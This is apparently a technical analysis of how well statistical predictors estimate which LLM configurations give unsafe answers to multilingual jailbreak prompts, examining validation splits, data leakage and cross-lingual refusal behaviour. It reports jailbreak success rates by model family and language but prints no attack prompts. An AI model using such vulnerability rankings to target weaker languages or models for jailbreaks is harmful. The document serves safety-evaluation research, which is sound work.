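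The paper's fit statistics offer a hint about which it was. AIC and BIC are two scores for comparing fitted models. Both start from the same measure of fit and add a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC, where n is the number of data points. For a model with k parameters,

BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2).

The paper gives an AIC of 608,648 and a BIC of 660,308 for the version with equal discrimination, which has 4,146 parameters. Together, these figures imply a sample size of about 1.9 million, which matches the number of responses rather than the 192,150 cells. So the team fitted its main model to single responses, and the simplest way to hold out a fifth of such data is to draw single responses. But the team could still have held out whole cells. The paper's text doesn't settle this, so the answer would have to come from the code that drew the split.

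Sibling settings, which share a base model, are close substitutes. The comparison of configurations showed that their fitted abilities are nearly equal. Their adjustments for particular languages are also nearly equal, differing by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.377 between base models with similar jailbreak success rates. But these abilities and adjustments are averages over many prompts, so two settings with the same ability could still fail on different prompts.

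Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa across the settings of each base model to check agreement prompt by prompt. Kappa ranged from 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.76 for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1, with a median of 0.59.

A kappa of this size is more informative than it may sound, because unsafe responses are rare. GPT-4o mini has a kappa of 0.675 and gives unsafe responses about 6.5 percent of the time. Treat each setting's outcome on a prompt as one verdict, and write p for the overall unsafe rate and κ for kappa. Then, if one setting's verdict is unsafe, the chance that another setting's verdict is unsafe too is roughly

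p + κ(1 − p) = 0.065 + 0.675 × 0.935 = 0.70.

If the first verdict is safe, the chance that the second is unsafe is about 2 percent. A tester could therefore predict a hidden cell by copying the verdict from the same model at another temperature. Among a single model's responses, this method has an AUC of (1 + κ)/2, or about 0.80 at the median kappa. That figure uses only one copied verdict, while the fitting data would usually contain more than twenty responses from related settings.

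None of the seven predictors in the study can do this, because the IRT equation has no term for one configuration's behaviour on one prompt and the rate predictors all average over larger groups. The 7.2 remaining repeats of a hidden response can affect its prediction only through terms shared with many other responses. These repeats make up about 1.5 percent of the evidence for τ and a far smaller share of the evidence for θ. The sibling settings supply more, but still only about 5 percent of the evidence for τ. The full model's AUC of 0.939 is therefore probably not much inflated, whichever way the team drew the split.

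The choice between hiding single responses and hiding whole cells would matter much more for a more flexible predictor. A simple example is a predictor that averages the visible repeats in the hidden response's own cell. It would be hard to beat when the analyst hides single responses, because it has about seven answers from the same model to the same question, but it has nothing to average when the analyst hides whole cells. A large neural network could learn the same shortcut without anyone noticing. So if another team reports an AUC of 0.96 on randomly hidden single responses, its predictor may be better at predicting missing cells, or it may only reuse answers from cells it has already seen. The shortcut would work best in English, where models' answers varied least between repeats, and less well in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where they varied most.

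The remedy is to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Entrants in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest run by the Stanford lab AIMS, predict whether AI systems will answer benchmark questions correctly. Every repeat counts as a separate target, but the organisers keep all recorded responses to a question together when they divide the questions into those whose answers entrants may see and those used for scoring. The test questions also come from benchmarks missing from the training data, which makes the contest much harder than filling gaps.

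In the safety table, the natural block would be all responses from one base model to one prompt in one language. With 16 base models, 315 prompts and 10 languages, that gives 50,400 blocks, most of them with 40 responses. Some close copies may still be split between the training and test sets, because the study counts Gemini 2.5 Flash and its preview version as separate base models, and does the same for Flash-Lite. A cautious analyst would group each preview with its final release.

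### What near-duplicates were worth on BIG-bench

A random split can help a predictor by leaving near-duplicates of the test records in its training data. In 2023, Ye and colleagues predicted the scores of models such as GPT-3 and PaLM on the BIG-bench tasks. Each record gave the model family, model size, task, number of worked examples in the prompt (0, 1, 2, 3 or 5) and score. Under a random split, when the predictor has to estimate a model's score with two examples, its training data often includes the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. The team called this a relatively easy setting and built harder ones by holding out related records together.

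The table gives the share of variance (R²) that three of their predictors explained under each split. The additive baseline adds one number for the model and one for the task. Boosted trees and neural networks can also learn how particular models behave on particular tasks.

| Records hidden together | Additive baseline | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: single records at random | 0.707 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
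| One model on one task, with any number of examples | 0.706 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| One family on one task at all sizes, with a fixed number of examples | 0.658 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| One family on one task, at all sizes and with any number of examples | 0.654 | 0.821 | 0.892 |
| A set of families on a set of tasks, as one block | 0.623 | 0.771 | 0.860 |

The second row is the closest parallel to hiding all of a model's temperature settings together. The additive baseline performs almost as well there as on the random split. Unexplained variance rises from about 5 to 7.5 percent for the neural network and from 5 to 9 percent for the boosted trees. Near-duplicates helped the predictors that were flexible enough to use them. The IRT model resembles the additive baseline in that it combines a number for the configuration with numbers for the prompt and language, which is further reason to think that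 near-duplicates contributed little to its score.

The random split also hid the neural network's advantage over boosted trees. The two tie at 0.951 on random records, but the network is better by almost 0.09 on the hardest split in the table, so someone who had run only the random split would have had no reason to prefer it.

The variation between random folds would not have been a warning either. The standard deviation of the trees' score was 0.0025 across the random folds and 0.045 across the folds of the hardest split. Random folds resemble one another because they all draw on the same families and tasks. The five random folds in the safety study gave nearly identical results for the same reason. Their agreement shows that the score hardly depended on how the folds were drawn, but not how much it would vary between developers.

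Even the hardest split in the table is interpolation, because the fitting data include every family and every task. Ye and colleagues also tried withholding a family's largest model from the fitting data. The neural network explained 70 percent of the variance for the largest GPT-3 model but 15 percent for the largest PaLM model, where its typical error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 under the random split. The fitting data included smaller PaLM models, but these evidently did little to help predict how much better the largest one would be. The exact drops in accuracy may not carry over to current models, but the effect of near-duplicates comes from the structure of the data, so it can occur in any table with repeated settings.

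### Recognising the source of a prompt

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a large gap in a related task, training classifiers to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. These classifiers label the prompt before any model has answered it, so they do not predict refusals. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including collections of jailbreaks, hidden instructions in emails, and ordinary questions. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed each prompt.

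Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier then ranked 88 of every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt in the wrong order, up from 4. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop also didn't show up on the official test portions of six of the datasets, where the AUC was 0.997, because these prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

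Fomin points to clues about which dataset each prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets left after two similar ones were merged, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can label a prompt from any of these eleven correctly just by recognising its dataset. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a second classifier given the same activations identified the right one 89 percent of the time.

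Datasets with only one kind of prompt can't fully explain the gap, however. Among five datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts, the average gap was even larger, at 12.5 points. On one of them, in which half the prompts were malicious, accuracy was 94.5 percent on the official test portion but 69.1 percent when the classifier had seen nothing from that dataset. It is also uncertain exactly which clues are responsible. When Fomin took a classifier built on more interpretable features and removed 14 that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Some of the fall in AUC could also come from pooling, because the 0.912 was calculated by ranking prompts scored by 17 different classifiers against one another, and their scores may not share a common scale.

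This result does not justify subtracting 8 points from the safety study's 0.939. A prompt's source dataset is a misleading clue for a prompt classifier because future attacks will not come from the same 18 collections. In a table of model responses, the corresponding clues are the model and the language, and a predictor can legitimately use both to fill in a missing entry, such as one in GPT-4o mini's Bengali results. Using them is a problem only when someone cites the score as evidence about a model or language outside the table.

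Fomin notes that even hiding a whole dataset gives too high a score if other datasets were built in the same way, and that the score may be too high or too low if none of the datasets resembles real traffic.

### When a random split is the right test

Many evaluations are incomplete, and the people who run them want only to fill in the missing results. For example, AIMS's *ReEval*, a published table of 183 language models and 84,327 test questions, has results for 37 percent of its entries, which leaves about 9.7 million gaps. Filling these gaps never requires predicting results for a model or question that is not already in the table.

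A random split is a better guide than a harder scheme for filling gaps among known models and languages, and the harder scheme can lead a tester to choose the wrong predictor. In the safety study, the prompt-by-language rate beat the full IRT model when the analyst held out a whole model family. A tester who chose the rate for that reason and then used it to fill scattered gaps would ignore all the information in the table about each model's ability.

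The hidden entries have to resemble the real gaps, which are often clustered. Zhang and colleagues treated their few invalid or missing responses as missing at random. But when they audited Grok in four languages, the developer's interface blocked 410 of 50,400 requests in Bengali and 114 in Swahili. When they repeated their analysis on XSafety, another multilingual set of safety prompts, interface errors forced them to drop eight Gemini configurations entirely. To test how well a predictor could fill gaps like those eight, an analyst would have to hide whole configurations.

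The share of hidden cells also matters. With a fifth of the cells hidden, the estimate of τ for a prompt in Bengali still draws on about 49 of the 61 configurations. A tester who wants to save a lot of money might run only a tenth of the cells, which would leave about six configurations for each τ. The score of 0.939 is little evidence of how well the predictor would work with so few. The analyst can test this by fitting the predictor to a random tenth of the cells and scoring it on the rest.

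Hiding whole cells, or blocks of sibling cells, imitates a tester who has saved runs by skipping some combinations of model, prompt and language. Hiding single responses makes little sense for this use, because it imitates a tester who has already run every prompt eight times and wants to know the results of two more runs.

A random split is most trustworthy when the tester chooses at random, before testing, which combinations to skip. The missing entries are then a random sample of the same table, like the entries the analyst hides for the test. Skipping a random fifth of the blocks in the safety study would have saved about 384,000 graded responses. The tester wouldn't need a predictor to estimate a model's overall jailbreak success rate, because the plain average of the collected responses is an unbiased estimate. The predictor would help find which skipped combinations are most likely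 to produce an unsafe answer.

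## Leave-one-language-out: predicting safety in an unseen language

Holding out Swahili from Zhang and colleagues' table removes 192,150 responses, a tenth of the total. Each configuration keeps 28,350 of its 31,500 responses, so the estimate of its general ability θ hardly changes. Each prompt keeps 5,490 of its 6,100 responses, plenty to estimate its difficulty β and discrimination α. But no data remain to estimate the three terms specific to Swahili, which are the language's general difficulty γ, each configuration's adjustment δ and each prompt's cross-lingual gap τ.

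When a term has no data, its estimate comes only from its prior. The horseshoe prior for τ peaks at zero, so zero is its most likely value. Analysts usually centre the priors for terms like γ and δ on zero too. All three terms are zero by definition for English, the reference language, so the full model predicts the same probability for Swahili as for English. In the invented example that introduced the three terms, a model had a 0.90 probability of responding safely to a prompt in English and 0.50 in Swahili. With Swahili held out, the full model would predict 0.90 for Swahili.

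### Why the cross-lingual gaps add nothing

The IRT models with and without τ both score 0.875 under LOLO because every τ in the hidden language is zero, so both models use the same equation for that language.

The same equation can still give different predictions if the two models have different values of β. The prompt about hot-wiring a car has a gap of 8.56 in Swahili, the largest in the study, and gaps above 5 in six other languages. In the full model, β for this prompt depends mainly on the English responses, because τ can absorb the differences in the other languages. With Swahili hidden, the full model would predict that the Swahili version is about as easy to refuse as the English one, which is badly wrong. Without τ, one β would have to fit all nine visible languages, so the model would predict a higher risk for the Swahili version.

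Differences like this would have to cancel almost exactly for both models to score 0.875. A simpler possibility is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the full model once and set τ to zero to get predictions for the version without it. The two versions would then make identical predictions under LOLO. That would also help explain why the version without τ had systematic calibration errors under the random split.

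Either way, the tie doesn't mean that nobody could predict the gaps in a new language. When the team looked for common patterns in its table of gaps, with 275 prompts and nine languages, two patterns accounted for 53 percent of the variance. The stronger one affected a prompt's gap in all nine languages alike. The other loosely separated Chinese, Arabic and Italian from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The first pattern is partly a result of measuring every gap from English, since a prompt that is unusually easy to refuse in English will have a positive gap everywhere else. It is useful for prediction all the same. An analyst could split each gap into two parts,

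τ_iL = u_i + v_iL,

where u_i is common to all languages other than English and v_iL is specific to one of them. Hiding Swahili would then remove v for Swahili but leave u, which the analyst could estimate from the other eight translations. The equation in the study has no common part, so the hot-wiring prompt's failures in Thai and Bengali do nothing to raise its predicted risk in Swahili.

### Why four predictors score exactly 0.500

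Four of the seven predictors score 0.500 under LOLO: the global rate, the language rate, the model-by-language rate and the prompt-by-language rate. The language rate would score 0.500 whatever the data, because all the hidden responses in a fold are in one language. A predictor that depends only on the language gives them all the same score, so every pair is a tie.

The model-by-language and prompt-by-language rates fail for a different reason. They need an average from the hidden language, which isn't available, so the analyst has to choose a substitute. Under LOFO, the model-by-language rate has no data on the hidden models, and its AUC of 0.541 is identical to that of the language rate, so the team's code apparently substituted the average for the language. The equivalent under LOLO would be to substitute the model's average over the visible languages, which would have given an AUC of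 0.701, the same as the model rate. The reported AUC of 0.500 suggests that the code used a single constant instead.

The drop to 0.500 therefore does not indicate how hard a language is to predict, because these predictors would have scored 0.500 even if every model had behaved in Swahili exactly as it did in English.

Zhang and colleagues write in the body of their paper that "language-conditioned baselines" fall to chance. The abstract is less precise, describing the IRT framework as staying predictive for a hidden language "unlike rate baselines". But the model rate is also a rate baseline, and its AUC is 0.701 under both LOLO and the random split, because hiding one language in ten barely changes a model's average. The IRT model clearly performs better, misordering 125 of every 1,000 pairs compared with 299 for the model rate. The model rate is still the strongest baseline here, even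 though it gives all 315 prompts the same score.

### The missing prompt rate

Under LOLO, the IRT model still has information about how safe each LLM is and how hard each prompt is to answer safely. The model rate reflects only the LLM's safety, and the other rate predictors also leave out prompt difficulty. A natural baseline would be a prompt rate, the share of safe responses to a prompt across all models and all visible languages. Zhang and colleagues did not test one, either alone or combined with the model rate.

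The toy table of four models and three prompts shows how much such a predictor can add. Its Swahili part has six safe and six unsafe cells, which gives 36 safe-unsafe pairs to rank. In English and Thai combined, all eight responses to prompt 1 were safe, as were five of eight for each of prompts 2 and 3. The last row of the table below adds the model's rate to the prompt's rate.

| Predictor, with Swahili hidden | Pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half | AUC |
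|---|---|---|
| Prompt-by-language rate | 18 of 36 | 0.50 |
| Model rate | 21 of 36 | 0.58 |
| Prompt rate over English and Thai | 30 of 36 | 0.83 |
| Model rate plus prompt rate | 31 of 36 | 0.86 |

Those figures come from invented data, but the study's own results give a rough idea of what a prompt rate might achieve on the real table. Under the random split, the prompt-by-language rate scored 0.894 without any information about the model. Removing the prompt-by-language detail from the IRT model lowered its score by 0.052. If the rate predictor's score fell by about as much, a plain prompt rate would score around 0.84. This is only a guess, but that score would close most of the gap between 0.701 and 0.875, and adding the model rate might close more.

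In the simplest IRT model, when every model has answered every prompt equally often, the estimate of a model's ability depends only on its total number of safe responses, and the estimate of a prompt's difficulty depends only on that prompt's total. The two rates contain the same information as these totals. Comparing the IRT model with the combined rates would therefore show what the more elaborate parts of the IRT model, such as discrimination, contribute in a new language. The team already has all the responses needed for this comparison.

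Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*, predicted how well language models would do on 11 tasks, such as question answering, in languages hidden from the predictor. One baseline was the model's average score on the same task in all the other languages. They report that for low-resource languages, which have little text to train on, predictors trained on a single task were sometimes worse than simple averaging.

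Simple averages also did about as well as IRT in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, where the task was to choose a shorter version of a test. The researchers picked half of the questions using data from one language, then checked whether that half ranked models in the same order as the full test did in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the typical rank correlation on maths questions was 0.949 when they picked questions with the simplest IRT model and 0.954 when they used average accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, the figures were 0.877 and 0.879.

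### Which question parameters carry over

A LOLO prediction relies on a prompt's difficulty and discrimination being similar in the hidden language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests this most directly, by fitting a separate IRT model in each language and comparing the results. Its maths benchmark, MGSM, has 250 word problems in 11 languages. It measures agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the questions fall in the same order in every language and about 0.09 when their order is random in each of the 11 languages.

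W was 0.544 for difficulty, which means an average rank correlation of about 0.50 between two languages, and 0.185 for discrimination, which means about 0.10. The second benchmark, Global MMLU, covers school and professional subjects in seven languages, so chance alone would give a W of about 0.14. Across its subject areas, W ranged from 0.514 to 0.659 for difficulty and from 0.134 to 0.319 for discrimination. The discrimination estimates agreed well when the researchers refitted the statistical model to separate halves of the language models within one language, so noise in the estimates doesn't explain the weak agreement across languages.

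If refusals behave the same way, discrimination could be a weak point in the safety predictor. Zhang and colleagues give each prompt a single discrimination value, α, for all languages. Under LOLO, they estimate α from nine languages and apply it to the tenth. An α that fits Italian and Korean might exaggerate the differences between models in Swahili. A predictor with equal discrimination for every prompt might predict just as well in a held-out language, but the seven predictors did not include one.

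Question difficulty also transfers unevenly between languages. On MGSM, the difficulty rankings correlated at 0.718 between German and Russian but at 0.190 between French and Telugu. After adjustment for the general difficulty of each language, 48 percent of the maths questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English, rising to 63 percent in Swahili and Telugu.

These are capability tests, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Refusals may depend more on wording, which could make the difficulty of safety prompts less stable across languages. The study also found more agreement in science subjects than in other Global MMLU subjects, so the amount of transfer depends on the content.

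Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, address unstable discrimination by giving each question separate discrimination parameters for its content and for the effects of language. They fitted their model to the answers of 25 language models on another knowledge benchmark, MMLU-ProX, in 29 languages. They then predicted unobserved combinations of question, model and language, and scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which rises as the probability assigned to the actual outcome falls. Cross-entropy was 11 to 16 percent lower than for the strongest baseline built from accuracy rates. Predicting single missing combinations is closer to a random split than to LOLO, so this is good evidence that IRT can fill gaps but weak evidence about how well it predicts results in a new language.

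### The order of responses and the level of safety

A company about to launch a chatbot in Swahili would probably want to know first how often it will give unsafe answers in that language. An AUC calculated within one language doesn't measure how well a predictor estimates that rate, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Holding out Swahili removes the data for γ, the term that sets the general level of safety in the language. Most of the resulting error can't show up in the AUC, though some can, because an unknown shift can also reorder prompts that differ in discrimination.

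Earlier users of LOLO wanted to predict the level of performance in the hidden language. In 2022, Ahuja and colleagues described LOLO as a popular setup, citing work from 2020 and 2021, and scored their predictors by the average error in predicted performance for each hidden language. Their inputs were facts about the language, such as the amount of training text, the similarity of its grammar and sounds to those of the language used for fine-tuning, and the number of pieces into which the model's tokenizer splits a typical word. The IRT model of Zhang and colleagues has no such inputs. It has one free parameter for each language, and the values for nine languages don't determine the tenth.

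A safety predictor could also use facts about languages, but it would have only nine examples to learn how those facts relate to safety. Most of the tasks Ahuja and colleagues studied had results in 7 to 11 languages, which they considered a severe shortage of data.

Another option is to collect a little evidence from the new language. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) predicted the translation quality of two fine-tuned models under both a random 70/30 split and LOLO. It compared predictors that used only facts about the languages and datasets with predictors that also used the scores of stand-ins that need less compute, such as a small translation model or the target model before fine-tuning. The table shows the typical error for NLLB, one of the two target models, on translation between Indonesian regional languages. Quality is scored from 0 to 100.

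| Inputs to the predictor (boosted trees) | Random split | LOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about languages and datasets | 1.11 | 8.28 |
| The same, plus scores from four stand-ins | 1.56 | 3.79 |

The best predictor changes with the validation scheme, as in the safety study. Some other predictors did far worse. For translation into and out of English, for example, a cubic regression's typical error for NLLB rose from about 16 under the random split to 236 under leave-one-language-out, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

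LOLO is less strict in this study than in the safety study because the stand-ins have already run in the hidden language. An equivalent safety test would run one cheap model on the 315 Swahili prompts and use its answers to predict those of the other models. With one response per prompt, this would require 315 graded responses instead of the 192,150 in the full Swahili data. Strict LOLO provides no estimate of γ or τ, while one model's answers would provide a rough estimate of γ and a very noisy one of τ.

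### Differences between the hidden languages

The IRT model's AUC averages 0.875 across languages and ranges from 0.765 to 0.910, so the model misorders 235 of every 1,000 pairs in the worst language and 90 in the best. Excluding the lowest score raises the average to about 0.89.

The predictor could plausibly score low on Javanese. The average size of the gaps in Javanese is 0.89, compared with 0.78 in Korean and 0.54 in Chinese, so setting τ to zero discards more there than in any other language. The three AI judges also disagreed most often about Javanese responses, in 16 percent of cases, so some of the predictor's apparent errors in Javanese may be judging errors.

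English is another candidate because it is the reference language, and its responses normally fix the values of θ and β. If the analyst hides English, nothing in the remaining data fixes them. Adding 1 to a prompt's difficulty and subtracting 1 from its τ in each of the other nine languages leaves every prediction for those languages unchanged, but it changes the prediction for English. The split between difficulty and τ then depends on the priors. Because the horseshoe prior favours gaps of zero, β will tend towards the value on which most of the nine translations agree, and the prediction for English will resemble the one for a typical translation. A cleaner method would be to choose a different reference language for that fold. Zhang and colleagues did refit their model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, but they did this to check the stability of their rankings.

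English was atypical in their data. It had the highest jailbreak success rate of the ten languages when the team pooled all 61 configurations, and it was the least safe language for 22 of them. The pattern also appeared in 6 of the 16 base models, so it does not depend on counting several settings of the same model. It was especially strong in Grok, where the eight configurations that answer without a reasoning step gave unsafe responses to 35.4 percent of English prompts and 18.8 percent of Bengali ones. For the eight with a reasoning step, the figures were 10.0 and 6.8 percent.

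Grok sometimes failed to understand other languages and gave useless answers that counted as safe, but in Javanese this explains little of the reversal. Zhang and colleagues found 2,040 such answers among 50,400 in Javanese. Removing them, along with invalid responses and requests that the developer's interface had blocked, raised the unsafe share in Javanese only from 15.4 to 16.1 percent, against 22.3 percent in English. The reversal also appeared on XSafety, whose makers used Google Translate. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the reversal occurs because harmful prompts written in English work best in English, since every model received the same prompts and yet the reversal depends on the developer. They have no explanation of the mechanism.

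The reversal causes trouble for LOLO because it differs between models. A predictor fitted to the other nine languages will rate Grok as safer in English than it is, and will overstate the risk in English for models that are safest in that language. It can therefore rank pairs of responses from the two kinds of model in the wrong order. If English were less safe by the same amount for every model, the error would mostly affect the overall level of predicted safety. The reversal also weakens the most obvious input, the amount of training text in a language. A predictor that learned from older models that less text means less safety would get the direction wrong for many current configurations.

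A milder, opposite problem is that the hidden language may be similar to some of the visible ones. Shared ancestry is a minor concern here, because only English, Italian and Bengali belong to the same language family. Similar amounts of training text may matter more, because one of the two main patterns in the gaps roughly separates languages by how much training text they have. For example, when the analyst hides Javanese, the predictor is still fitted on Bengali and Swahili. Ahuja and colleagues also used a stricter test than LOLO, hiding all the lower-resource languages at once and fitting the predictor only on languages such as English, German and Chinese. For the safety table, that would mean hiding at least Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together. This is the right test for a developer who has safety results only in major languages.

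### Translated prompts and local ones

Each prompt in the held-out language is a translation of a prompt that appears in the training data in nine other languages, so β remains available under LOLO. LOLO suits a tester who plans to run the same benchmark in a new language. It is less suited to predicting safety for people who use a chatbot in Swahili, because they will write their own prompts.

A request can be translated perfectly and still seem odd in the other language. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 prompts with large gaps and flawless translations, and the speakers judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One Bengali prompt asked for a politician's US Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 came across differently in the other language, for example as less threatening or more formal. Thirty hand-picked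 prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

*Lost in Translation?* (2026) also suggests that a language can affect some kinds of prompt more than others. The researchers translated two English collections of harmful prompts into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati and tested three large models. Attacks succeeded much more often in the Indic languages when the prompts used adversarial phrasing, but the increase was more moderate for harms that depend on context. A predictor that assumes prompts are as difficult in these languages as in English would miss this difference. The researchers conclude that translated benchmarks are a necessary first step but not sufficient.

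*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared translated prompts with local ones. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture and ways of speaking. The team examined the internal activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but didn't record whether the models refused. It subtracted the average activation for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal in English. It then calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction reappeared.

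Across three models and four languages, the share was below 10 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27 percent. Rewriting the prompts for local culture had little effect by comparison, changing the share by at most 3.2 percentage points. The directions for translated and local prompts were also almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. They were this similar partly because the team subtracted the same average for harmless prompts in both cases.

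Taken at face value, the small shares suggest that English results are a poor guide to safety in these languages, whereas the IRT model ranked responses well above chance in every hidden language. Both findings can be true, since the commercial models in the safety study may have had more multilingual safety training than small open ones, and a model may refuse through internal patterns other than the English direction. The similarity between translated and local prompts is mildly reassuring for LOLO, but it concerns averages over many prompts. The average activation can stay the same even if rewriting made some prompts much easier to refuse and others much harder, and a predictor of individual refusals must capture those changes.

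A more realistic test would fit the predictor on translated prompts and score it on prompts that native speakers wrote from scratch in the hidden language. Those prompts would have no β from other languages, so the predictor would need to estimate their difficulty from the text. Suitable data for predicting capabilities has existed for years. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) used LOLO to predict the scores of mBERT, an early multilingual model, on several tests. One of them was TyDiQA-GoldP, whose makers built the test set for each language independently to avoid the effects of translation. For safety, Zhang and colleagues know of no benchmark that is written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts.

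## Leave-one-family-out: predicting safety for an unseen developer's models

Holding out Grok removes 16 of the 61 configurations in Zhang and colleagues' table. The other 45 still provide 4,500 responses to each prompt, 450 in each language. This leaves about three quarters of the original data for estimating each prompt's difficulty, discrimination and cross-lingual gaps τ, but none for estimating the held-out models' general ability θ or their language-specific adjustments δ.

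The IRT equation still needs values for θ and δ, so the analyst must supply defaults. Nothing in the fitting data distinguishes one hidden model from another, so all 16 Grok configurations get the same default ability. Zhang and colleagues don't report the value they used. Two natural choices are zero, where analysts usually centre the prior, and the average ability of the visible models. With either choice, the IRT model makes the same prediction for every hidden configuration on a given prompt in a given language.

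The prompt-by-language rate uses no information about the model under any scheme. Hiding a family only removes some of the responses from each average, and the AUC falls from 0.894 under the random split to 0.863. The model rate uses only the model's own record, so when that record is hidden, it gives every response the same score and its AUC is 0.500.

The rate can predict well only because prompts that draw unsafe answers from four developers' models tend to draw them from the fifth developer's too. This fits with a factor analysis of the responses that the team ran before fitting the IRT model, in which the leading pattern was 7.4 times as strong as the second. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. On XSafety, the second set of prompts, the ratio was only 3.3, which the team calls borderline, so averages from other developers might be less useful there.

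### Does the missing ability explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rate's better performance to the lack of evidence about ability. They conclude that IRT's value in this setting is "interpretive rather than purely predictive".

This is probably right as far as it goes, but the scores suggest that it is only part of the explanation. Under the random split, the full IRT model leads the rate by 0.045, which is roughly what information about the model is worth. The rate then loses 0.031 when the family is hidden. A predictor that suffered both of these losses and no others would fall from 0.939 to 0.863, level with the rate. The IRT model falls to 0.834. The missing ability can explain why it loses its lead, but something else has to explain why it ends up 0.029 behind. (The hidden responses differ between the two schemes, so this arithmetic is rough.)

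A wrong default doesn't necessarily lower the AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A default that is too high for the whole family makes every prediction too optimistic, but it changes their order only if the error affects some prompts more than others. This can happen when prompts differ in discrimination.

In an invented example, prompt A has a discrimination of 3 and a difficulty of 0, and prompt B has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −0.5. Without the language terms, the quantity inside σ is 3θ for A and θ + 0.5 for B. The table gives this quantity, with the probability of a safe response in brackets, at two abilities from the study. The first is the average over all configurations, and the second is the average over Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations.

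| Ability θ | Prompt A | Prompt B | More likely to get a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2.76 (0.94) | 1.42 (0.81) | A |
| −0.36 | −1.08 (0.25) | 0.14 (0.53) | B |

An analyst who hides Grok and uses 0.92 as the default will rank A above B, when the non-reasoning Grok models are in fact more likely to respond safely to B. Consider pairs that consist of one safe and one unsafe response, one to each prompt. The correct order ranks 77 percent of these pairs correctly, and the default order ranks 23 percent correctly. (An appendix to the study gives the average ability as 1.30 instead of 0.92, but the example works with either figure.)

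Write b for a prompt's total difficulty in a language, β + γ + τ. Two prompts with different discriminations have equal scores at the ability

θ* = (α_A b_A − α_B b_B) / (α_A − α_B),

which is 0.25 here. A wrong default reverses the order of a pair only if θ* lies between the default and the true ability. The further a family is from the default, the more pairs the predictor gets wrong.

If both prompts have the same discrimination α, the difference between their scores is

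α(θ − b_A) − α(θ − b_B) = α(b_B − b_A).

If all discriminations in an IRT model are equal, the hidden family's ability θ cancels when prompts are compared, so its default value cannot change their order. The model would get the same LOFO score whether the analyst set θ to −5 or to 5. A wrong δ, however, shifts the scores in only one language, so it can reorder prompts across languages even when all discriminations are equal.

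The example shows how a missing ability can lower an AUC, but it doesn't explain why the prompt-by-language rate performs better. When Grok is held out, most of the remaining models are safer than Grok's non-reasoning ones. They will usually answer A safely more often than B, so the rate also ranks A above B and makes the same mistake.

Explaining the remaining 0.029 requires finding errors that the IRT model makes and the rate does not. A badly chosen default could be one. If the team left the hidden abilities at zero, A would score 0 and B would score 0.5, so the IRT model would put B first. That order is wrong for a family of average ability, and the team could have seen this from the averages of the visible models. The default for δ raises a similar problem. Outside English, δ averages −0.26, which is part of the typical difference between English and the other languages. The rate includes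 it automatically, but an IRT model that sets δ to zero leaves it out.

The prior on τ may also do some harm because it keeps many cross-lingual gaps close to zero, whereas the rate is computed directly from hundreds of responses for each prompt and language. Under the random split, the IRT model's information about each configuration would have outweighed any such harm.

The two predictors also differ in that the rate averages the outcomes of many visible models, while the IRT model makes a prediction for one model with the default ability. Suppose half of the visible models have an ability of 2.20 and half have −0.36, which averages 0.92. Averaging their outcomes gives a safe rate of 0.63 for prompt A and 0.74 for prompt B, but a model with an ability of 0.92 is more likely to respond safely to A. The averaged rates are the right probabilities for a response from a new model drawn at random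 from the same population, but they don't guarantee a better AUC. If every hidden family consisted entirely of one kind of model or the other, ranking A first would give an average AUC of 0.55 across the two kinds, and ranking B first would give 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues could separate these explanations without collecting more data. Their version with equal discriminations would remove the effect of the default ability on the order. Setting δ to its average over the visible models would restore the typical language differences. Averaging the IRT predictions over all the visible configurations would make the IRT model comparable with the rate. Any remaining deficit would then point to the prior on τ or the form of the equation.

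### Differences inside a family, and between families

Each predictor gives every configuration in a hidden family the same score on a given prompt and language, so neither can separate the family's safe configurations from its unsafe ones. How much this worsens the predictions depends on the family.

| Family | Jailbreak success rate, safest to least safe configuration | Configurations least safe in English |
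|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

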